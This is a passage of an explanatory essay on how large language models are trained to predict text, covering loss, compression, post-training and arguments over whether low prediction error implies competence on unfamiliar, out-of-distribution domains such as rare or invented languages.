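# Large language models as predictors of text, and what low prediction error implies about unfamiliar domains

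## How a language model is fitted to reduce prediction error

A large language model, such as GPT, Claude, Llama or Mistral, is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers first fit the network to an enormous body of writing, mostly web pages, plus books, code and scientific papers. The only goal of this fitting is to give high probability to the text that actually comes next. The resulting systems can translate, summarise and write programs, although nobody programmed a translation routine into them.

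People draw opposite conclusions from the fact that language models are trained to predict text. Some argue that a system good enough at predicting human writing must have acquired the reasoning behind it, and so will cope with new problems. Others argue that such a system can only recombine its training text, and will fail when a problem departs from it. Both groups infer performance on new problems from a fact about training, and they need further premises to do so. Judging those premises requires a fairly exact understanding of what the training does.

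### Tokens, context and probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before training starts, developers build a tokenizer, a separate program that cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get their own token and rarer ones are split, so "unfamiliarity" might become "un", "familiar" and "ity". *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six openly released models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, five of which share a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest model's vocabulary has only 64,256 tokens, so its tokenizer cuts the same text into more pieces.

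The network uses the context, which is the tokens before the one to be predicted, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each of the results by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in *Speech and Language Processing* with a toy vocabulary of four words and the context "So long and thanks for". The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts them to 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

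To generate text, software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again. Many tasks can be framed as predicting the next token. If the context is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue for the answer, then "Charles" should be a likely next token, and after "Charles", "Darwin". To classify a sentence's sentiment, Jurafsky and Martin suggest ending the context just before the verdict and checking whether "positive" or "negative" has the higher probability.

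### The loss

During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, nothing needs to be generated. The corpus already contains the next token, so the training program can compare it with the network's probabilities. The measure of error is the loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.001 gives 6.9. There is no upper limit as the probability approaches zero. Over a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $q$ standing for the model's probabilities, the average loss is

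$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the network gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 as they came up.

| Actual token | Probability the model gave it | Loss (−ln of the probability) |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| second | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| third | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| fourth | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| mean | | 1.151 |

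The mean loss is 1.151 nats, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Half of the total loss comes from the fourth token. Raising *e* to the power of the mean loss gives the perplexity, here 3.16. A model that spread its probability evenly over 3.16 tokens at every step would have the same mean loss, if fractional tokens were possible. Perplexity and loss can each be calculated from the other, and researchers use whichever is more convenient. The loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

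When the training program computes the loss, the context is always the true text from the corpus, a practice called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). Even if the network put most of its probability on a wrong word, the next prediction still starts from the right one. The loss therefore doesn't measure how well the model predicts after it has added several mistakes of its own to the context, which often happens during generation.

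### One training step

The network computes the scores from the context by multiplying and adding, using adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion of them, though it uses only about 24 billion to predict any one token. The parameters start at random values, so the first predictions are useless. Training changes them a little at a time to reduce the loss.

In each training step, the program runs the network on a batch of text and computes the average loss. It then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

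The gradient has a very simple form at the network's output. Write $z_v$ for the score of token $v$ and $p_v$ for its probability after softmax. The loss on one prediction is minus the score of the actual token plus $\ln \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Differentiating with respect to $z_v$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - y_v,$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) sets out this derivation for current language models. In the four-word example, if the text really continues with "all", the gradient is −0.56 for "all" and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the other words. Moving against it raises the score of "all" and lowers the rest, each in proportion to the probability it had taken. Subtracting that gradient from the scores once would lift the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.64.

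The network computes its scores afresh for every context, so training changes them by adjusting the network's parameters. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. It starts with the difference $p - y$ and works backwards, first through the matrix that produces the scores and then layer by layer through the rest of the network. Although the loss measures only next-token prediction, the computations at an early token also feed into much later predictions, so an error at the end of a long passage changes how the network processes the beginning.

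Each training example adjusts the parameters to make the text that occurred more probable, and these adjustments often conflict. If the corpus continues a context with "all" six times in ten and with "the" the other four, the adjustments to the scores balance when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

The training procedure does not specify any tasks. Karpathy's *microgpt* is a complete program for training and running a small GPT-type model in 200 lines of Python. It contains a dataset, a tokenizer, code for computing gradients, the network, a rule for updating the parameters, a training loop and a loop for generating text. "Everything else is just efficiency," Karpathy adds. The trained parameters contain no list of tasks either, so a developer cannot look up an entry for multiplication. Training on "The square root of 4 is 2" and on "The author of 'A Room of One's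 Own' is Virginia Woolf", both examples from Jurafsky and Martin, updates the same parameters by the same formula. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers mostly harness abilities that come out of "a much simpler and less interpretable process" rather than designing them one by one. The objective therefore specifies how the network should score on the corpus, but not the internal procedure for reaching that score.

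### The floor under the loss

No amount of training brings the loss to zero, since text is partly unpredictable. To see how much of the loss a better model could remove, let $P$ be the probability distribution that the texts come from and $Q$ the distribution that the model assigns. The expected loss on a text $x$ from $P$ is the average of $-\ln Q(x)$. Adding and subtracting $\ln P(x)$ inside the average splits it in two, as *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) does line by line:

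$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[-\ln Q(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[-\ln P(x)]}_{H(P)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\!\left[\ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

The term $H(P)$ is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even if the true probabilities are known. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P$ to $Q$, the extra loss from errors in the model's probabilities.

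If a context continues with "tea" 75% of the time and with "coffee" 25% of the time, the entropy of the next word is 0.562 nats. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.562 and a divergence of zero. If the model assigns 50% to each word, the expected loss is 0.693. If it assigns 90% to "tea" and 10% to "coffee", its loss falls slightly on "tea" but rises much more on "coffee", and the expected loss is 0.655. If it assigns all its probability to "tea", the expected loss is infinite.

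No set of probabilities can do better than 0.562, because of the standard inequality $\ln u \le u - 1$. If we set $u = Q(x)/P(x)$ and average over $P$, the inequality implies that the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ cannot exceed zero. The divergence is minus that average, so it cannot be negative, and no model, however large, can have an expected loss below the entropy.

The lowest achievable loss depends on how much context the model can see. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) defines it separately for each context length, because a word that is hard to predict from the previous sentence may be nearly certain given the previous chapter. This minimum can't be determined from a model's loss alone. A loss of 0.69 on the tea-and-coffee context could come from a mediocre model of somewhat predictable text, or from a perfect model of a fair coin. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A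 Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, note that separating the model's error from the text's inherent entropy requires knowing that entropy, which in turn requires human judgement. A cruder method is to take the lowest loss among many models as an approximate upper bound on the entropy, since every model's expected loss is at least the entropy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) obtains a bound of about 0.71 bits per byte this way for its own collection of texts, though the true entropy could be lower.

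All of this concerns text from $P$, the training distribution, which is narrower than "language" because it is only the mixture of text the developers assembled. They filter web pages for quality, remove duplicates and decide how much code or mathematics to include. The mixture can also include synthetic text, and the K2 Team put roughly 10 trillion tokens of it into their pretraining data. A network can lower its loss on the training text by memorising it, so developers estimate the expected loss on held-out text, which comes from the same mixture but was kept out of training.

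By the same algebra, the cross-entropy on text from another distribution $R$ is $H(R) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R \,\|\, Q)$. Training lowers $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$, but the identity does not determine whether training also lowers $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R \,\|\, Q)$.

The average loss weights each prediction by how often its context occurs in $P$. Suppose one kind of passage accounts for one token in a million, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.001 where a good model would give it 0.9. The extra loss on each of those tokens is 6.8 nats, a severe error, but it adds only 0.0000068 nats to the average. On a test made up entirely of such passages, the model's average loss would be 6.8 nats higher than the good model's.

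Even well inside the corpus, average prediction error covers very different kinds of writing. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to the habit of reporting perplexity on one undivided block of held-out text, and built *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures a model's fit to 546 domains.

### Prediction as compression

The loss can also be read as the size of a compressed file. A technique called arithmetic coding turns any model that assigns probabilities to the next token into a program for lossless compression. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share belonging to the actual first token, divides that share among the possible second tokens, and so on. With the four probabilities from the worked example, the interval shrinks to a width of 0.5, then 0.125, then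 0.1, then 0.01. Any number inside the final interval identifies the text. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover every token.

Specifying an interval of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits. Since $w$ is the product of the token probabilities, each token adds $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the code length of a whole text as exactly the sum of these terms. In the example, the four tokens take 1, 2, 0.32 and 3.32 bits, for a total of 6.64, which is four times the mean loss of 1.151 nats, converted to bits. Rounding adds a bit or two for the entire text, which is negligible for a long one. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that ordinary language model training already optimises for maximum compression. These code lengths assume that the recipient already has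 the model, so they exclude the size of the model itself.

Counting bits also avoids a problem with perplexity. Perplexity is an average per token, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that it is very sensitive to how the tokenizer cuts the text. Suppose another model gave the example text the same probability of 0.01, but its tokenizer split the text into three tokens instead of four. Its perplexity would be 4.64 instead of 3.16, although the two models predict the text equally well. The compressed size would still be 6.64 bits. Dividing that size by the number of bytes in the original text, which does not depend on the tokenizer, gives a fairer comparison. The entropy estimate of 0.71 bits per byte uses this unit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

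Mathematically, the equivalence between prediction and compression is only a change of units. A text from an unfamiliar source takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it, and if $p$ is low enough, the "compressed" file is larger than the original.

### The stages after pretraining

Pretraining produces what developers call a base model, which goes through several more stages before public use. Mid-training continues with the same loss on a smaller and more selective corpus. The K2 Team trained their largest model on about 1.9 trillion tokens in this stage, after 15.1 trillion in pretraining, and extended its context from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) finds such a stage in several frontier coding models, including GLM-5 and Composer 2. Post-training, which comes next, usually includes instruction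 tuning, which still minimises the cross-entropy loss, but on requests paired with suitable responses. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, without comparing each prediction with a given next token. The scores may reflect human preferences or, in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, correctness in fields such as mathematics and programming. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. For SmolLM3, a small open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures of 37.5 billion tokens and 8 trillion respectively. Post-training affects what a model can do much more than that ratio suggests, but the pretraining loss does not measure this effect. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring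 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Mowshowitz reckons that a measure confined to pretraining misses at least half of what matters.

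## Two arguments from the objective: that prediction demands understanding, and that it rules it out

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used a detective novel to explain why better prediction should bring better understanding. He was talking to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 (transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). The novel has a complicated plot with many characters and clues, and on the last page the detective gathers everyone to announce who committed the crime. The next word is the culprit's name, and predicting it well seems to require solving the case.

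Solving the case does lower the loss. With ten suspects, a network that had picked up only the style of detective fiction might give each name a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30 nats on the criminal's name. A network that gave that name a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.11 nats. But anything else that raises the probability of the right name also lowers the loss. Detective novelists often choose an unlikely culprit, so a network could beat chance by favouring the character nobody has accused. If the corpus contains the novel or a plot summary, the network could memorise the answer.

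### The argument that prediction requires understanding

The general argument has four premises:

1. People, facts and physical processes produced the text in the corpus, and the text carries information about them.
2. Once a network has exploited the easier patterns, it can lower its loss further only by modelling what produced the text.
3. Training lowers the loss that far.
4. A network that models a chemist well enough to predict her writing can also solve her problems.

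Text carries more information about the world than one might expect. Sutskever calls it "a projection of the world" and gives colour as an example. A network that has never processed an image can still learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, because what people write reflects how colours look. But it needs far more text to learn this than it would if it also had pictures.

There is also some evidence that prediction leads networks to represent what influences a text's wording. Before the first GPT, OpenAI researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Sutskever recalls that one of its neurons corresponded to the sentiment of the review. Sentiment affects the wording of nearly every sentence in a review, so representing it lowers the loss throughout. Solving the detective's case helps predict only one word. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, it would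 reduce the loss by about 2.2 nats in total, or 0.00002 nats per token, so it's much less obvious that training would lead a network to learn to do it.

Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list could choose the primes and multiply them. A network that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict what comes next. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what happened, while a network predicting that section has to anticipate how the experiment came out. Reducing the network's prediction error can therefore require more skill than the people who wrote the text had.

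Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers, even though their training would reward it, so a reward for a skill doesn't show that a model will learn it. Some readers objected in the comments that the title describes what GPTs are, while the argument only describes their training task. Another pointed out that the minimum of a loss function reveals little about the loss a particular system can reach. I think these objections don't refute the point about the ceiling, but they do mean that the premise about how far training lowers the loss needs separate support. It is also unknown how low the loss must go for a given skill to appear. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked in a post, which Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

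Sutskever has also argued that a predictor could go beyond the people who wrote its corpus. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested asking a network what a hypothetical person with great insight and wisdom would do. If the network has learned from ordinary people how thoughts and characteristics lead to behaviour, it might extrapolate to an extraordinary person, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". This is a claim about unfamiliar input, and low loss on ordinary people's writing doesn't imply it. In a talk published by Stanford eCorner (2023), Sutskever added the assumption that artificial neurons may not be very different from biological ones, so a large network that predicts words well may not be very different from a person speaking. If so, the network's design would give some reason to expect human-like extrapolation, but its loss would not, because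 a network that worked quite differently could have the same loss.

Pachocki puts the argument in terms of compression, describing the process behind models' abilities as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. This equivalence needs qualifying when computing time is limited. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that next-token predictors are equivalent to order-preserving compressors, whose encoded files sort in the same order as the originals. Other compressors can do things that predictors can't if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist.

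In the list of primes, each line gives a product and then its two prime factors. If each prime has about 1,000 bits, a compressor that reads the whole line first can store the two primes in 2,000 bits and recompute the product. A next-token predictor needs about 2,000 bits for the product and, unless it can factor it, roughly another 1,000 for the first prime. A compressor can therefore do well by using the procedure that produced the text, even if it can't reverse that procedure.

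### Guarantees for text like the training text

Some theorems now make parts of the argument precise. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, ask whether a model with low next-token loss also produces longer passages that resemble real text. The answer isn't obvious, because each word can be plausible after the few before it while the passage as a whole makes no sense.

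They consider tests that read the beginning of a document and the next $k$ tokens, and output 0 or 1. A test might output 1 whenever a calculation contains a mistake. Write $P$ for the source of the training text, $Q$ for the model and $s$ for the beginning of a document. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones:

$$a(d) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[\Pr\nolimits_Q(d=1 \mid s) - \Pr\nolimits_P(d=1 \mid s)\big].$$

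If the advantage is close to zero for every test up to some size, none of those tests can reliably tell the model's text from the real text. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising next-token loss leads to a model for which this is true.

The proof turns any successful test into a way of lowering the loss. Suppose a test flags 21% of the model's continuations but only 1% of the real ones, so its advantage $a$ is 0.2. Multiplying the probability of each flagged continuation by $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.82, at suitably spaced positions, and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, lowers the loss by at least $a^2/4k$ per token, where $k$ is the length of the continuation in tokens. When $k$ is 10, this is 0.001 nats. A somewhat larger network can carry out the correction internally. So if the best larger network barely improves on the best smaller one, no test within the size limit can have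 a large advantage against the smaller one. Minimising the loss limits the advantage of all these tests at once, without anyone having to identify them.

Cao and Vempala apply this to a corpus of mathematical derivations. If a small network can check the derivations, a model that minimises the loss will produce derivations that pass the check almost as often as the real ones do. That's a strong result for an objective that mentions only the next token. It does depend on some generous assumptions:

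- The theorem covers recurrent networks, which carry information forward in a working memory. Current language models mostly use another design, the transformer.
- Training has to find the lowest loss that a network of each size can reach, and gradient descent may not.
- The bound on the network's size grows only polynomially with $k$, but the bound on its running time grows at least exponentially.

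The running time explains how the theorem fits with the difficulty of factoring. A test can quickly check proposed factors by multiplying them, so a model that passed every such test would have to get them right, which is possible with exponential time. Cao and Vempala also show that, on the usual assumption that factoring is intractable, ordinary language models will fail to complete sentences such as "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" once the numbers are large enough.

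The definition draws $s$ from $P$, which matters for unfamiliar input because the theorem then bounds only the average advantage over beginnings of real training documents. Suppose the bound is $\varepsilon$ and some class makes up a fraction $\delta$ of the documents. A test that outputs 0 on everything outside the class has an overall advantage of $\delta$ times its advantage within the class, so the advantage within the class can be as large as $\varepsilon/\delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the class makes up one document in a thousand, this limit is 10. No advantage can exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this class, and the model could get every calculation in it wrong. The theorem also guarantees nothing about documents that never occur under $P$.

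*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) derives a different ability, in-context learning, from the same objective. The term usually means doing a new task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the parameters. The paper defines it more broadly, as any reduction in loss as the model receives more context. Its argument starts with the expected loss on a document, which is a sum over positions. A model that minimises this sum has the lowest possible loss at every position. If the statistics of the text don't change from one position to the next, extra context never makes the next token harder to predict on average, and usually makes it easier. A well-trained model's loss must therefore fall as the model receives more context.

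The effect is larger when the corpus mixes several sources and each document comes from only one of them. Suppose half of the training documents record tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the other half record tosses of a coin that does so 10% of the time. The best estimate of the probability of heads on the first toss is 50%. After one head it rises to 82%, because the document probably comes from the first coin, and after many tosses it settles near 90% or 10%. As the model adapts to the coin, its expected loss per toss falls from 0.693 nats to 0.325, even though its parameters stay fixed.

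Riechers and colleagues checked the theory by training transformers on artificial sequences with known statistics. For independent tosses of one biased coin, the theory predicts no in-context learning, since earlier tosses give no information about later ones. For a process that never produces two 1s in a row, the loss should reach its final level after one token. For processes with longer memories, it should take more tokens. During training, the networks' losses converged to the predicted curves.

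But the adaptation depends on what else was in the corpus, as Riechers and colleagues stress. If the ideal model from the coin example is given a new coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it still has only two hypotheses, and after enough tosses it assigns nearly all its probability to the 90% coin. Its expected loss is then 0.984 nats per toss, worse than the 0.693 it would get by always predicting 50%. A model with the lowest possible loss on the training documents has to behave this way, so this isn't a failure of training. Training on a more varied set of coins would have helped. Riechers and colleagues limit their result to text from the training distribution and call the out-of-distribution case "a crucial open question".

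*On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) relates a transformer's generalisation to the number of training sequences, their length and the number of parameters. Bounds of this kind also compare a model's loss on its training sample only with its expected loss on new text from the same source.

### Compressing images and audio with a text model

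A 2023 experiment seems to go further than any of these theorems. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues used a language model trained mainly on text to compress images and audio. To shrink these files at all, the model must have found regularities in data very unlike most of its corpus.

This is limited evidence of understanding. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and sound waves repeat. A network that has learned to continue whatever pattern appears in its context can exploit both regularities without representing what the picture shows or what the speaker is saying. The standard program gzip, which has learned nothing, compresses many kinds of file by looking for repetitions of recent data within a window of 32 kilobytes.

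Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, turned gzip into a text generator by giving it some Shakespeare and searching for continuations that compressed well. The output is laid out like a play, with the speakers' names in capitals, and has lines such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel". So a program can compress Shakespeare with very little of the competence one would want from a model of Shakespeare. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, has since repeated the general method of Delétang and colleagues with the Qwen3 language models, with gzip as one of the comparisons.

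I take the 2023 result as decent evidence that some of what a network learns from text carries over to other media, probably including a general ability to pick up patterns from context. It counts against the idea that language models can only repeat phrases from their corpus. It doesn't show that a model which compresses photographs could answer questions about them.

### The argument that a predictor can't understand

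The opposite argument also starts from the training task. Training rewards a network only for predicting tokens, so on this view the network can only reproduce statistical patterns in its corpus. Reasoning about a new problem takes more than that, so the network would fail on problems where those patterns don't apply.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the most careful version of the argument that prediction rules out understanding. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate. These intentions concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Because a language model's training data contains only form, they conclude that the model has no way to learn meaning.

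Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It listens to two English speakers, A and B, until it can predict B's replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and poses as B, and small talk goes well. When A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, the octopus can plausibly reply "Cool idea, great job!", since B often said that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help building a weapon. The octopus has never connected "stick" with any object, so it has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on it.

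Bender and Koller grant that the octopus has low loss on familiar conversation, but deny that its competence extends to new situations. The octopus, however, has only heard two people chatting about island life. A web corpus includes survival manuals, physics textbooks and stories about bears, so the same request may be much more familiar to a language model. Sutskever's example of colours also suggests that a network can recover a good deal of the world's structure from text alone. Bender and Koller could answer that the octopus also learns which words behave alike, and still couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects. That seems right to me. But many problems, including most of mathematics and programming, are posed and answered in text, and solving them doesn't require identifying physical objects.

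According to a comment on the LessWrong forum essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Koller predicted that correctly completing "Three plus five equals" would be beyond "any pure LM". But later base models could do such sums, and in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The proofs are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than the sums are, because their argument covers only systems trained only to predict strings, and today's leading systems are also trained with reinforcement learning.

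*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) repeats the argument about form and adds experimental evidence that high test scores can mislead, which Bender and Koller's paper describes in detail. BERT, an early language model from Google, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When researchers added altered versions of the questions so that particular words no longer hinted at the answer, its score fell to chance. In another experiment, BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another partly by how many words they shared, and it scored well below chance on examples designed to make this method fail. These results show that a model can pass a test by a method that fails on slightly different input. However, they are findings about BERT on those tests, and no one could have predicted them from the training objective alone.

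*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes the 2021 paper's best-known phrase, which describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". The essay argues that this critique fails on some interpretations and holds on others, and that people keep arguing about different claims because nobody defined the critique clearly. The interpretation that matters for unfamiliar problems is that the model can only recombine pieces of its training text, but nothing in the training task establishes this.

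The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call a closely related mistake the redescription fallacy, which is to describe a system in low-level terms and conclude from that description alone that it lacks some higher-level ability. A chess computer only switches transistors on and off, but it still plays chess. Similarly, it may be true that a language model only predicts the next token, but ruling out reasoning requires looking at how it computes the prediction.

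Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar reply by comparing language models with brains. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when a prediction is wrong. If so, learning by prediction can't rule out understanding, because people learn this way and understand things. The theory might be wrong, and brains differ from language models in many ways. Even if the comparison holds, it shows only that prediction and understanding are compatible.

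There is also a mathematical reply, which is that any method for answering questions, however clever, can be written as a next-token predictor that gives high probability to the next token of the method's answer. More generally, as *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out, the chain rule of probability breaks any distribution over whole texts into a series of next-token probabilities. Producing one token at a time therefore doesn't limit what a sufficiently powerful system can express, but the chain rule doesn't guarantee that training will find the clever method.

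### Do errors compound?

A different version of the "only a predictor" argument concerns length. Bachmann and Nagarajan credit it to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, among others, and trace related ideas back to earlier work on imitation learning. Suppose a question has exactly one correct answer of $n$ tokens, and the model gets each token wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ when everything before it is right. The chance of producing the whole answer correctly is about

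$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer is right 13% of the time. For a 10,000-token answer to be right half the time, the error rate must be about 0.007%. Because of teacher forcing, a model may also have had little practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

The formula treats the first wrong token as fatal. In most text it isn't, because there are many ways to write a correct proof or a working program, and a writer can notice a mistake and go back. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a program around the model could check for errors and backtrack. For example, if the 200 tokens are divided into 20 steps of 10, each step succeeds 90.4% of the time. With a perfect checker and up to three independent attempts at each step, the chance of completing all 20 rises to about 98%, even though the model's error rate per token is unchanged.

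A real checker will miss some mistakes, and repeated attempts may fail for the same reason. Both problems are likely to be worse in an unfamiliar field. If a model has learned something false about an obscure legal system, it may make the same error on every attempt and then miss it when checking its own answers. But in mathematics, a proof checker can reject a bad step even when nothing like it appeared in the model's training data. So whether errors compound depends a lot on what else can catch them, which the training objective doesn't determine.

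Bachmann and Nagarajan are more worried about the assumption that $\varepsilon$ is small. They found a simple path-finding task on which next-token training never produced an accurate predictor, even for problems like those in the training data. The assumption is weaker still for unfamiliar problems, because an error rate measured on ordinary text could greatly underestimate the error in a new domain, or overestimate it if the new domain is simpler.

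### The missing premise about unfamiliar input

The first argument extends to unfamiliar problems only if we add the premise that the procedure that gave the network its low loss on the corpus also works on the new input. Two networks could predict the corpus equally well, one by adding numbers digit by digit with carrying and the other by having memorised a great many sums, but only the first could handle sums longer than any in the corpus. Greene describes pretraining as done with "the hope that the absorbed regularities will help predict future sequences", and "hope" seems about right when those sequences come from an unfamiliar domain.

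The second argument depends on the opposite premise, that training on prediction can't produce a procedure that works beyond the corpus. This is a much stronger claim than saying that training sometimes fails to produce one. The loss gives no reason to believe the stronger claim, since a general procedure for addition lowers the loss on sums in the corpus just as well as memorising them does.

Sutskever later sounded less confident about generalisation. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He wondered whether models make mistakes where the pretraining data happens to give less support, but he found this difficult to reason about because it is hard to understand how a model relies on that data.

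## What makes a domain unfamiliar to a model

Arguments about whether a model that predicts text well also understands it depend on how the model handles unfamiliar input, so "unfamiliar" needs a definition. A text can be new without being unfamiliar. Nearly every sentence in tomorrow's newspaper will be new, but it will resemble millions of sentences in the training corpus. Unfamiliar input is therefore usually defined as out-of-distribution input, meaning input that is absent from the training distribution or very improbable under it.

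The support of a distribution is the set of texts to which it gives a probability above zero. If an input lies outside the support, more text from the same source would never include it, and the loss does not constrain the model's predictions there. Other inputs lie inside the support but are so rare that the corpus contains few or none of them. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish these cases as a mismatch of support and a shift in density. Nobody has fixed a threshold for how improbable an input must be to count as unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity is a matter of degree.

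### Six kinds of unfamiliarity

Inputs can be improbable for quite different reasons, and translation has an example of each.

| What is unfamiliar | Example in translation |
|---|---|
| Rare material | A language with very little writing online |
| A new combination of known parts | An invented language whose grammar and word list are in the prompt |
| Greater length or depth | A whole book instead of a page |
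| A familiar task under a changed rule | Translation into English, but with every verb at the end of its clause |
| Facts later than the corpus | A technical term that a standards body redefined last week |
| Situations the model's own actions create | Chapter 20 of a novel, after the model got a character's name wrong in chapter 3 |

Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages are rare in training text. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe a translation system they built at Meta for more than 1,600 of them. They estimate that earlier models could interpret only about 200 languages well enough. They also found that these models could often interpret a poorly supported language but not write it, so a language can be familiar enough for one task but not for another.

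How unfamiliar a domain is to a model depends on its resemblance to what the model has already seen, as well as on its rarity. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested translation from 21 constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon. On a scale of 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, open-weight models averaged 35.2 on languages that borrowed their vocabulary from natural languages and 14.5 on languages whose creators made the words up. For example, an Interlingua sentence that begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere" is half readable to anyone who knows English and some Spanish, even if they have never heard of Interlingua.

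In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) tested models on new combinations of known parts. They generated pairs of invented languages and put the complete grammar in the prompt, without example translations. Earlier research had found that models translating a little-documented language relied on examples and made little use of the grammar, but here GPT-5's translations matched the answer key almost every time when the grammars were small and the sentences short. Accuracy hardly changed when the target language put the object first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1% of natural languages. Changing the script had a large effect, even though the underlying rules stayed the same. GPT-5 did worse in Cyrillic than in Latin letters, worse again in Hebrew, and got nothing right in Hebrew with vowel marks.

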